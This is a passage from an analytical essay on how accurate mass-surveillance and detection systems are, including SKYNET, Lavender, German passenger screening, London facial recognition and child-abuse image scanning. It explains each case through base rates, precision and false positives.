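The British cases are good evidence that bulk powers sometimes help a great deal, but we can infer little from them about how often, because the agencies chose which cases to present. The NSA also chose its own cases, which made their weakness more damaging. Strong cases chosen this way are less impressive, because the agencies may also have run thousands of useless searches. MI5 made 20,042 applications to use bulk acquisition data in 2015 alone, while the review describes 25 cases from roughly a decade.

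Anderson found that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception achieved its purpose and kept no count of failed searches of personal datasets. Managers told him that when a search failed, analysts tried others until they succeeded. He had the impression that the agencies thought the value of interception was too obvious to need measuring. As a result, neither the precision nor the recall of these searches is known.

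The evidence also lacked a comparison group. MI5 said that bulk data had played a significant part in every major counterterrorism investigation of the previous decade, including the investigations into all seven plots the authorities had disrupted since November 2014. But all of MI5's investigators used bulk data, so it would have featured in their successes and failures even if it had made no difference. The internal documents are more persuasive, because officials wrote many of them for one another. In some, officials admitted failures, including hacking operations that had crashed the targets' computers, but still treated bulk data as essential.

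Defenders can reply that a proper trial is impossible. Seven plots in less than two years are too few to compare two groups, no government would withhold data on half its suspects to see what happened, and terrorists could learn from detailed results what to avoid. Anderson added that successful operations usually combine many sources, so expecting one source to account for the result is simplistic.

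This argument is convincing for plots but much less so for leads, which are common. MI5 received hundreds of new leads every week, and GCHQ sorted through about 1,600 in the days after terrorist attacks in France. An agency could record what became of each lead. It could also give the same old cases to two teams of analysts, only one of which had bulk data. A security-cleared reviewer could then publish the totals.

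### What is known of AI in the British agencies

An internal MI5 paper from July 2015 said that machine learning and predictive analytics held "additional promise" for the agency's bulk data. Anderson warned that such techniques could also increase the intrusion. His only recommendation was a panel of independent technical experts, and Parliament included this panel in the Investigatory Powers Act later in 2016.

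The agencies have since disclosed little. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said they were using AI to summarize material, suggest ideas and find key information in large volumes of data. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes from leaks, procurement requests and official statements that the agencies' AI can likely analyze sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify intelligence targets.

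These are inferences, and the evidence for investment is firmer than the evidence for any particular use. In July 2025, for example, the government allocated another £330 million over four years to a national security fund whose investments may include AI. The error rates of the agencies' models are not public. It is also unclear what "identify intelligence targets" means in practice, which matters because the difficulty of the task depends on who is being searched. Real suspects are relatively common in a list of 1,600 leads that a model ranks after an attack, but a model that searches a whole population for suspicious behavior faces the same base rate problem as any other test.

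## Scoring whole populations for militants: SKYNET and Lavender

At least two systems have reportedly searched a whole population for militants. The NSA's SKYNET scored phones in Pakistan to find al-Qaeda's couriers. Lavender, according to Israeli intelligence officers, scored the people of Gaza to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By the NSA's own error rates, most of the people SKYNET flagged were probably innocent, while Israeli checkers reportedly found that 90% of Lavender's flags were correct. This difference doesn't show that Lavender was the better model, because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan, and the Israeli army seems to have defined "militant" loosely.

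### How SKYNET ranked 55 million phones

Osama bin Laden sent his messages by courier, and the CIA found his hiding place partly by tracking a courier's phone. In June 2012, a year after his death, NSA analysts described their search for other couriers in slides that The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). They had a handful of phones they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They scored all of the roughly 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan, instead of using contact chaining.

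Software reduced each phone's metadata to 80 features. The Intercept (2015) gives examples from a second set of slides: trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight stays, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that received calls but never made any.

The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and flagged the phones closest to that average. When they set it to catch half of the couriers, it also flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across the country. They then tried a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data and sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone has used more than a certain number of cell towers. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Unlike the first detector,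 a forest can treat two habits as suspicious only when they occur together.

With recall still at 50%, the random forest had a false positive rate of 0.18%. After the analysts gave it more examples to learn from, the rate fell to 0.008%. Across 55 million phones, the first rate would flag 99,000 innocent people and the second 4,400, if each person has one phone.

How many of the flags would be correct depends on the number of couriers, which nobody knows. Bayes' rule gives these results for two guesses:

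| Couriers in Pakistan | False positive rate | Couriers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

These results are poor even though the model was very good by ordinary standards. At the lower false positive rate, a courier was 6,250 times as likely to be flagged as someone who wasn't a courier. But if there are only 100 couriers among 55 million people, that ratio would have to be about 550,000 for a flagged person to have an even chance of being a courier.

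### What seven phones can prove

The error rates are unreliable because the analysts had only seven phones known to belong to couriers. They held out one of these phones at a time, trained the model on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked how highly it scored the held-out phone.

Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the slides and objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that he also said the results would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. The NSA avoided this mistake for the couriers by holding out one phone at a time, which is a standard method. It is less clear whether the analysts also held out the random phones. If they did not, the model could partly memorize which phones were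 innocent, and the actual false positive rate would be higher.

Ball's point about numbers is harder to answer. With seven phones, a recall of 50% means the model identified three or four. If it identified four, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 18% to 90%. This range assumes the seven were a random sample of couriers, but they were the ones the NSA had managed to find. Couriers who were better at hiding may use their phones differently. Two of the phones may also have belonged to one person, or to two people who traveled together, in which case the model could have recognized the held-out phone by its resemblance to the other.

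The rate of 0.008% is even less reliable. To get more examples, the analysts searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. So the new examples were not confirmed couriers, and the analysts had picked them partly for the behavior that the model was supposed to discover. The reports might also have mentioned the seven known phones. If they did, and the analysts did not remove those phones, the model was tested on phones that were already in its training data.

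0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight phones. The count could easily have been four or fifteen by chance, so the estimate for the whole country could be from about 2,000 to 9,000 people.

Another measure on the same slides, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from about 1/10 to 1/14 when the analysts added the new examples. It gives a courier 1 point for ranking first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages the points. With seven phones, one courier dropping from fifth place to far down the list would account for the whole change.

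The analysts also ran the model on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, about 33 times the 0.64 expected in a random 500. This is better evidence that the model had found something, but the 21 were not necessarily couriers. The visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The analysts wrote that the result made them believe they were on the right track, though in their summary they said more cautiously that it was "hopefully" a sign that the detector worked well outside the test.

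### How a journalist came out on top

To show off the model, the analysts picked out the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. (Many later accounts have him at the top of the entire list, which the slides do not show.)

Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his recorded messages. His job was to travel to places where militants lived and talk to people who knew them. A courier does much the same, so location and calling data contain little to tell the two apart. A model given Zaidan's identity or his published work could easily have done so.

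The analysts, however, did not present flagging Zaidan as a mistake. Their slide gave his number in a government database of suspected terrorists and labeled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either, and letters from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda's leaders regarded him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with. In one letter, bin Laden worried that someone might be tracking Zaidan. The agency was checking its model against its own files, so if Zaidan's file was wrong, the error made the model look more accurate.

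Zaidan's score was a reasonable result if the goal was to find phones that might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders, though spying on a reporter endangers his sources. If the goal was to find members of al-Qaeda, the evidence suggests the same score was a false positive.

### Whether SKYNET killed thousands

*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016), an article on the technology site Ars Technica, was much more alarming. It suggested that many of the estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 might have been innocent and mislabeled by the model.

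Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed this, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts. The slides describe a ranked list for analysts to investigate, and they contain no evidence that anyone used it as a list of people to strike. Killing a courier would also defeat the purpose of finding him, which is to follow him to his employer.

The numbers and dates support Robbins. Even the smaller estimate of 4,400 false flags exceeds the total number of people killed, so the United States cannot have been striking everyone the model flagged. The drone campaign also peaked in 2010, two years before the analysts called their findings "preliminary".

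But a list of leads can still contribute to a death. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other documents from Snowden indicate that metadata helped identify drone targets. A high score could have strengthened a case against someone already under suspicion. No public evidence shows that this happened, but outsiders have had little chance to find out. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who believed his government was trying to kill him, sued, but a judge dismissed the case after the government invoked state secrets. The NSA did not answer when the site asked whether it still used the program.

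### Lavender, as Israeli officers described it

A Lavender flag allegedly did often lead to a strike, after very little investigation. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based this account on six Israeli intelligence officers who had taken part in the war in Gaza.

The idea predates the war. In a book published under a pen name in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and proposed a machine to remove it. The book listed features the machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, which many innocent people also do during a war.

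Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to officers' claims that Fortune (2024) reported but could not verify. At its peak, the list of suspected militants contained 37,000 people. One officer told The Guardian that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and the total changed with the definition of a Hamas operative, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. People just below any threshold are less likely to be militants than those above it, so when an army lowers the threshold to get a longer list, the added names contain a larger share of mistakes.

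About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people on the list. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then gave general approval for using the list. Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

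At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. At an hour per name, the review would take about 18 years. The check could catch some mistakes, because the militant groups' armed wings had no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that the system was wrong. But about half of all civilians are male, so learning that someone is male can at most double the odds that he is a militant. That would raise a precision of 90% to about 95%, or less if most of the people wrongly listed were men. The check could not clear a male relative who had borrowed a militant's phone, or a man with the same name as a militant.

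The officers also said that the army usually bombed these men at home at night, when their families were there, and that another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when the men got home. If so, even a perfectly accurate list would have led to the deaths of many people who were not on it, and wrongly listing a man could have led to the deaths of a whole household with no militant in it.

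### The army's denial and the evidence since

The Conversation reported that in 2024 the Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's abbreviation for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026 with testimony from 24 anonymous members of the military (Abraham and Szor, 2026).

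The army published a detailed response in October, which Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*. The army said that Lavender was a database that "assists intelligence analysts", not a list of targets approved for attack, and that AI had never selected targets independently. It said that authorized intelligence officers identify targets and operational commanders decide whether to strike. It also denied that its directives had ever automatically authorized strikes expected to kill a fixed number of civilians. A military official had earlier told i24NEWS (2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had served only in the first.

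There is little dispute that later stages exist. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that Abraham's own 2024 report mentioned a collateral damage assessment after the human check. That assessment estimates how many bystanders a strike will kill. It can reduce the number of deaths, but it does not correct a mistake about whether the target is a militant.

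Much of the army's response is also compatible with the officers' account. If an officer approves a name after 20 seconds because the software suggested it, an authorized human has identified the target and the AI has not acted independently. One officer said he had contributed nothing except a "stamp of approval", which fits research showing that people tend to defer to machines.

The most useful missing figure is how often officers rejected Lavender's suggestions. If 10% of the names were wrong and reviewers were catching the mistakes, they should have rejected about 10%. A rate near zero would support the officers' account. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026), the army had not disclosed the rate by December 7, 2026, or said how many civilians and combatants the disputed strikes had killed. The Guardian says that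 some of the witnesses took part in the final approval of strikes, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents. This makes the general account more credible than anonymous interviews alone would. But the 90% figure comes from a reported internal check that nobody outside the army has been able to repeat.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI's main effect was to supply enough targets for a bombing campaign the government already wanted, so accuracy is the wrong thing to focus on. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. These figures are consistent with his argument, but they include buildings as well as people and do not show how many targets came from Lavender.

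### Why Lavender looks so much more accurate

Taking the reported figures at face value, 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants. Suppose that 40,000 of them really belonged to the armed groups. The false positive rate was then 3,700 out of 2.26 million, or 0.16%, which is almost the same as SKYNET's initial 0.18%. (Among adult men alone it would be roughly four times as high.)

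Yet Lavender's precision was 90%, whereas SKYNET's would have been 0.05% if Pakistan had 100 couriers. The main cause is the difference in base rates, since about one person in 58 was a militant in the Gaza example, while only one phone in 550,000 belonged to a courier in Pakistan. Lavender's recall would also be higher in this example, at 83% instead of 50%, but that explains very little of the gap.

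Lavender's developers also had many more known cases to learn from than the seven available for SKYNET, and a sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate precision to within a few percentage points. The main concern is therefore what the checkers counted as correct.

An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people worked for it without fighting for it, and affiliation with Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Civil defense workers, who rescue people and put out fires, are civilians under the laws of war, and police officers generally are too.

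Suppose a quarter of the 33,300 people whom the checkers would have counted as correct were affiliated with Hamas only in this looser sense. If the checkers had counted only fighters, precision would have been 67.5%, with about 12,000 people wrongly marked instead of 3,700, even though the list was the same. The real share is unknown because the army has not published the definition its checkers used.

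In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That finding depends on facts about the system that the army disputes. But the concern about the training data does not depend on how long officers spent on each name. If the training examples of militants include civil defense workers, the model learns how those workers use their phones and flags people with similar patterns. A more capable model trained on the same examples would flag such people more reliably, and its measured accuracy would rise if the check used the same definition of a militant.

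## Matching against watch lists: air passengers and faces in the street

Recognizing people on a watch list is easier than predicting who is a militant, the task given to SKYNET and Lavender. Accuracy depends on how much the data reveal about a person's identity, and an airline booking reveals much less than a face. In the first months of Germany's system for checking air passengers, more than 99% of its alerts were wrong. London's police cameras now get fewer than 1% of their alerts wrong.

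### Names without birth dates

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office began comparing airline bookings with police lists of wanted people in August 2018. By the spring of 2019 it had screened about 1.2 million passengers, and the software had produced 94,098 hits. Officials checked every hit by hand, confirmed 277 of them (0.3%) and rejected the rest as wrong matches.

The federal government (Bundesregierung) blamed the false matches on the airlines' data, which mostly lacked birth dates, in its written answer *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019). It disagreed with opposition members of parliament, who suspected that the software handled foreign names and different spellings poorly. The software was designed to compare a first name, a last name and a birth date, according to the government's later answer, *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt*. Without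 the birth date, it could compare only the name. It also searched the aliases of wanted people, which gave a passenger with a common name more chances to match.

By a rough calculation, comparing birth dates as well as names would have removed almost all the wrong hits. Adult passengers' birth dates are spread over some 20,000 days, so a stranger who shares a wanted person's name has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing the birth date too. If each of the 93,821 wrong hits was a different stranger, only about five would have remained, and precision would have risen from 0.3% to about 98%. A more capable model could have done little with the original bookings, because a common name doesn't show which of the people who share it bought the ticket.

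The newest figures look much better. Germany screened 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting people each time they flew, although the EU's highest court had by then restricted such screening on flights within the EU. According to the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the software produced about 247,000 cases, and officials confirmed 100,406 (41%).

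But most of the confirmed matches probably came from alerts on objects, such as wanted passports. Officials made 76,204 referrals because of such alerts, and a passport number is close to unique. The system began comparing document numbers continuously only in June 2019, after the 94,098 hits. If each of those referrals was a separate case, and every document match was correct, the remaining matches were right about 14% of the time. That is still nearly 50 times the rate at the start, perhaps because the data from airlines became more complete.

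Germany's early results were also unusually bad. The European Commission (2020) reported that across the EU in 2019, automatic checks flagged 0.59% of passengers and officials passed on 0.11% after review, or about one in five of those flagged.

A confirmed match often leads to a much milder measure than arrest. In 2025 officers found 12,819 wanted people at German airports and arrested 1,556 of them. In most of the other cases they searched the person, discreetly recorded the journey or found out where the person was living.

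### From a face to an alert

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) usually mounts its cameras on a van in a busy street and checks the faces of everyone who walks past against a watch list. The EU's AI Act bans police from doing this in real time except for a few listed purposes, but it does not apply in Britain.

The software finds each face in the video and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software on many photographs of the same people so that it learns to give pictures of one person more similar templates than pictures of different people. The software compares the passer-by's template with that of every photograph on the watch list and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches the threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

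This technology performed badly when the Met first tried it, between 2016 and 2019. The force gave two University of Essex academics access to six of its trials, and they could verify only eight of the system's 42 matches as correct (Fussey and Murray, 2019, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*). Precision was therefore at least 19%, since the unverified matches were not necessarily wrong. The Met attacked the findings (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*).

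The results are now very different. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from January 6 to October 16, 2026, with a threshold of 0.64 and a watch list of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, of which 17 were false, so precision was 99.4% (2,861/2,878). The Met counted about 50 of the other alerts as true without confirming them, but even if all of these were wrong, precision would be just under 98%.

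Dividing the 2,861 true alerts by the number of faces gives the share of passers-by who were on the list, about 1 in 1,600. The real share is somewhat higher, because the cameras missed some people. Here is how London compares with Germany's early passenger checks:

| | German air passengers, 2018 to spring 2019 | London faces, January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | About 1.2 million | About 4.65 million |
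| Flags | 94,098 | 2,878 |
| Correct flags | 277 | 2,861 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 99.4% |
| Targets found, as a share of people screened | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,600 |
| False positive rate | Up to 8% | About 1 in 270,000 |

SKYNET and Lavender had similar false positive rates but very different base rates. The base rates for the German and London systems differ by a factor of less than three, while their false positive rates differ by a factor of about 20,000. At Germany's base rate, about 98% of the London cameras' matches would still have been correct. The 99% test from the terrorist example would have wrongly flagged 46,500 Londoners.

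### Why so few false alerts are possible

The rate of 1 in 270,000 understates how well the software tells faces apart, because the software compared each face with about 18,000 others. Of some 84 billion comparisons, only 17 led to a false alert, or about one in five billion.

The software can be this accurate because the task suits it. A face is distinctive and changes slowly, whereas terrorists and couriers don't share any behavior that sets them apart from everyone else. Training data is plentiful because any two photographs of the same person make an example, while the NSA had only seven couriers' phones to work with. Police photographs of suspects are usually clear and taken from the front. The Met can also set a high threshold for a match, because missing a wanted person on one afternoon is not a disaster.

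False alerts fell from 87.5% of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South West Londoner. Longer watch lists do not explain the improvement since the trials. Doubling a list doubles both the number of listed people who might walk past and the number of people an innocent passer-by could be mistaken for, so true and false alerts both roughly double and precision hardly changes. The remaining explanations are better software, a stricter threshold and better pictures, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

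A low false positive rate is still no use if the people sought are not there. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at London railway stations in 2026. After scanning 330,000 faces, the system had produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. The trial went on to scan over 500,000 faces, cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

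At the Met's rate, the first 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 correct alerts. The totals do not show whether very few people on the railway police's list passed the cameras or the system failed to recognize them. The false positive rate was no higher than the Met's.

### Thresholds, and who bears the false alerts

The best independent evidence on the Met's software is a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, using volunteers whose identities it knew. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, found that at a threshold of 0.6 the system recognized 89% of the people on the watch list. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 passers-by when the list held 10,000 people. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that threshold or higher, but at lower thresholds the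 system wrongly flagged Black people more often.

The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* presents this as evidence that police can use the system fairly at the right settings. That reading is reasonable, but a high threshold leaves so few false alerts that a test can hardly detect a difference between groups, even if there is one.

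In the year to September 2025, the Met's street cameras wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers arrested none of the ten and did not stop four of them. The Met said the racial imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If 30% were, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would be for Black people is about 1 in 600. If half were, it is about 1 in 18. The Met often deploys in areas with large Black populations, such as Croydon and Brixton, but 50% seems high for all its deployments together, so chance alone is a weak explanation.

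The software may still be equally accurate for every group in each comparison. If Black people are overrepresented on the watch list, a Black passer-by has more people to be mistaken for, so false alerts will fall on Black people more often.

Eight people in a year is few for a city of nine million, but a false alert can be unpleasant. Officers held Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, for 30 minutes after a false match. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest even though he showed them several identity documents, the South West Londoner reported. He challenged the Met's use of the technology in court, and the court ruled in 2026 that it was lawful, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

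### What 99% precision leaves out

The Met's precision measures only whether the software recognized the right person. It does not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, because nobody knows who they were. The NPL's figure of 89% offers some guidance, but the Met now uses a higher threshold, which must lower recall. People who want to avoid the police can also look down or cover their faces.

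It also doesn't show whether the person belonged on the list. Big Brother Watch complained in a 2025 response to the Met's annual report that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's lists can also include people who must obey court conditions, such as registered sex offenders. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that an alert during the fixed-camera trial in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence for one such offender. Checking on these people may be worthwhile, but it is a broader use than catching fugitives.

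Many correct alerts also lead to no further action. In the 2026 record, about 1,500 of the 2,878 alerts led to an arrest, while about 1,050 (37%) ended in "no action". The record does not give the reasons. An officer may have found that the person was obeying their court conditions, that the list was out of date, or that the person had disappeared into the crowd. Precision is therefore 99% if a correct alert is one that identifies the right person, but about 52% if it is one that leads to an arrest.

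This is still a good result compared with the earlier cases, and the arrests matter. In the year to September 2025, the Met made 962 arrests with the technology, including 549 of people wanted by the courts and 347 of people wanted by the Met itself, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the Croydon trial, but this compares the area only with itself a year earlier, and crime may have been falling anyway.

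### One poor picture against millions of photographs

Police also use facial recognition to identify an unknown person in a picture, often a frame from a shop's security camera. They compare the face with millions of photographs, mostly of people who have nothing to do with the crime.

Searching millions of photographs for one face is much more error-prone than checking a face against a much smaller watch list. Suppose that software made one false match in five billion comparisons, as in London. If a detective searched 20 million photographs for someone who was not among them, the chance of a false match would be 0.4%. That is over 1,000 times London's rate per face, just because the face is compared with more photographs. Poor images add to the risk. A blurred frame taken from above rarely scores as high as a clear picture, so the police have to lower the threshold for a match or use none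 at all.

Many systems only return a list of the most similar faces. Researchers told the UK Parliament that in these searches a person, rather than the software, makes the identification by choosing from the list. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, but the top candidate may still look remarkably like the culprit. A larger database makes a close resemblance more likely.

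The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software that British police use to search their national database and found a serious bias. At one of the software's lower settings, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that the government and police had not told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office said that police training and procedures protected the public from the bias, but asked inspectors to check.

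The Guardian reported that police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision because forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

In the United States, such searches have led to a series of wrongful arrests. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after a search with a poor frame from the shop's video returned his old driver's license photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photographs. This identification added very little evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a person comparing the same two faces was likely to make the same mistake.

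Other kinds of evidence, such as a suspect's height or whereabouts, would have helped more. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant, although the victim had not described a pregnant woman. In 2025 New York police jailed Trevis Williams for more than two days over an offense committed by a man about eight inches shorter. The same year, a face search by police in North Dakota led to the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, for bank fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

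These cases show that an officer's check catches errors only if it uses information the software did not have. They do not give an error rate, because American police do not publish how many searches they run or how many lead to a correct arrest.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now runs this kind of search on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government collections of about 200 million images for a name and immigration records. Even if the app were as accurate per comparison as London's cameras, about one in 25 scans of people who were not in the collections would produce a false match. The error rate is likely to be higher when the officer takes a quick photograph of an unwilling person in bad light. In a court case in Oregon, an officer testified that the app had returned two different names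 for the same woman.

London's officers can correct a false alert by checking a passport, though Thompson's case shows that they do not always accept one. ICE appears to have weakened this check as a matter of policy. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated a match as a "definitive" finding of a person's immigration status. He said an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated otherwise.

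## Scanning private messages and chatbot conversations for rare crimes

Companies that scan private messages for pictures of child sexual abuse mostly look for copies of pictures already identified, which largely avoids the false matches that lookalikes cause in face searches. But some also use AI to find new pictures, or adults who are grooming a child for abuse. These targets are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as in the search for terrorists. AI companies face the same problem when they monitor chatbot conversations for people planning violence.

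### Recognizing a picture and judging one

To find known abuse pictures, companies compare hashes, which are strings of numbers computed from each picture. Child-protection organizations keep lists of the hashes of pictures that analysts have confirmed as abuse. When a user sends a picture, the company computes its hash and checks it against the list. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, describes the pattern of light and dark in a picture. A cropped or resized copy gets nearly the same numbers, and the software counts it as a match if the difference is small enough.

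Tests suggest that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), an evaluation of voluntary scanning. At that rate, Microsoft should have had less than one false match among the roughly 21 billion items it scanned in 2023 and 2024, yet it reversed its decisions on 34. Most of these errors probably had nothing to do with the matching itself. A match shows that two pictures are the same, but someone still had to decide correctly that the first one was illegal. At Google, human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54%.

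Fingerprints cannfind new pictures, which may show a child who is still being abused. To find these, companies use a classifier, a model trained on many examples to estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. This is much harder than matching fingerprints because the classifier has no original to compare with. A 17-year-old can look exactly like a 19-year-old, and a parent's photograph of a child in the bath can resemble a criminal one. Whatever threshold a company sets for flagging pictures, the classifier will misjudge some of them.

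Thorn, which makes such a classifier, claims that it can be set to "a 99% precision rate". The European Commission cites this claim and explains that it means a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even if the classifier catches every abuse picture, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives 99% precision only when about one picture in 11 shows abuse. In 2024, Microsoft identified abuse in about 26,000 of 9.6 billion items, or one in 370,000. A classifier with that false positive rate would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those items, and its precision would be about 0.3%.

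Human reviewers could remove these mistakes. At ten seconds each, checking 9.6 million items would take about 13 full-time employees a year, which Microsoft could easily afford. But strangers would see millions of innocent private pictures, and a classifier for abuse would tend to select the most intimate ones. This loss of privacy makes an error rate of one in a thousand, which is excellent for most software, much worse here than one in 50 billion.

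Detecting grooming is harder still, because the evidence is in the conversation. Yubo, an app on which young people meet strangers, had moderators check the conversations and new pictures that its software flagged. They took no action on 20% of the cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024. That is good precision, but the same software would do worse on ordinary email, where grooming is probably far rarer. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the error rates of grooming detection could wrongly implicate a large part of the EU's population. A language model that reads the whole conversation should make fewer mistakes than older software that scores suspicious phrases, but it has to read more of people's private messages, and it still can't tell whether someone who claims to be 15 is telling the truth.

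### A photograph for the doctor

The best-documented wrongful accusation began in San Francisco in February 2021, when a father, whom The New York Times identified only as Mark, noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers.

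Two days later Google disabled Mark's account because of "harmful content". He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which Google also provided. He explained what had happened and appealed, but Google refused to restore the account. Google had also reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark then asked Google again to restore the account, and it still refused.

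These pictures could not have been on any fingerprint list, because Mark had just taken them. The classifier correctly detected that they showed a naked child. His messages with the doctor showed that he had an innocent reason for taking them, and the police found those messages once they had access to everything else. A more capable model could also have found the explanation and spared Mark the investigation, if Google had given it access to his medical messages.

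### From a match to a crime

Most large American platforms send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police around the world. Germany's federal police received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, and 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to the country's interior ministry, federal police and child abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of the relevant reports, the police passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities, the head of the federal police said in heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

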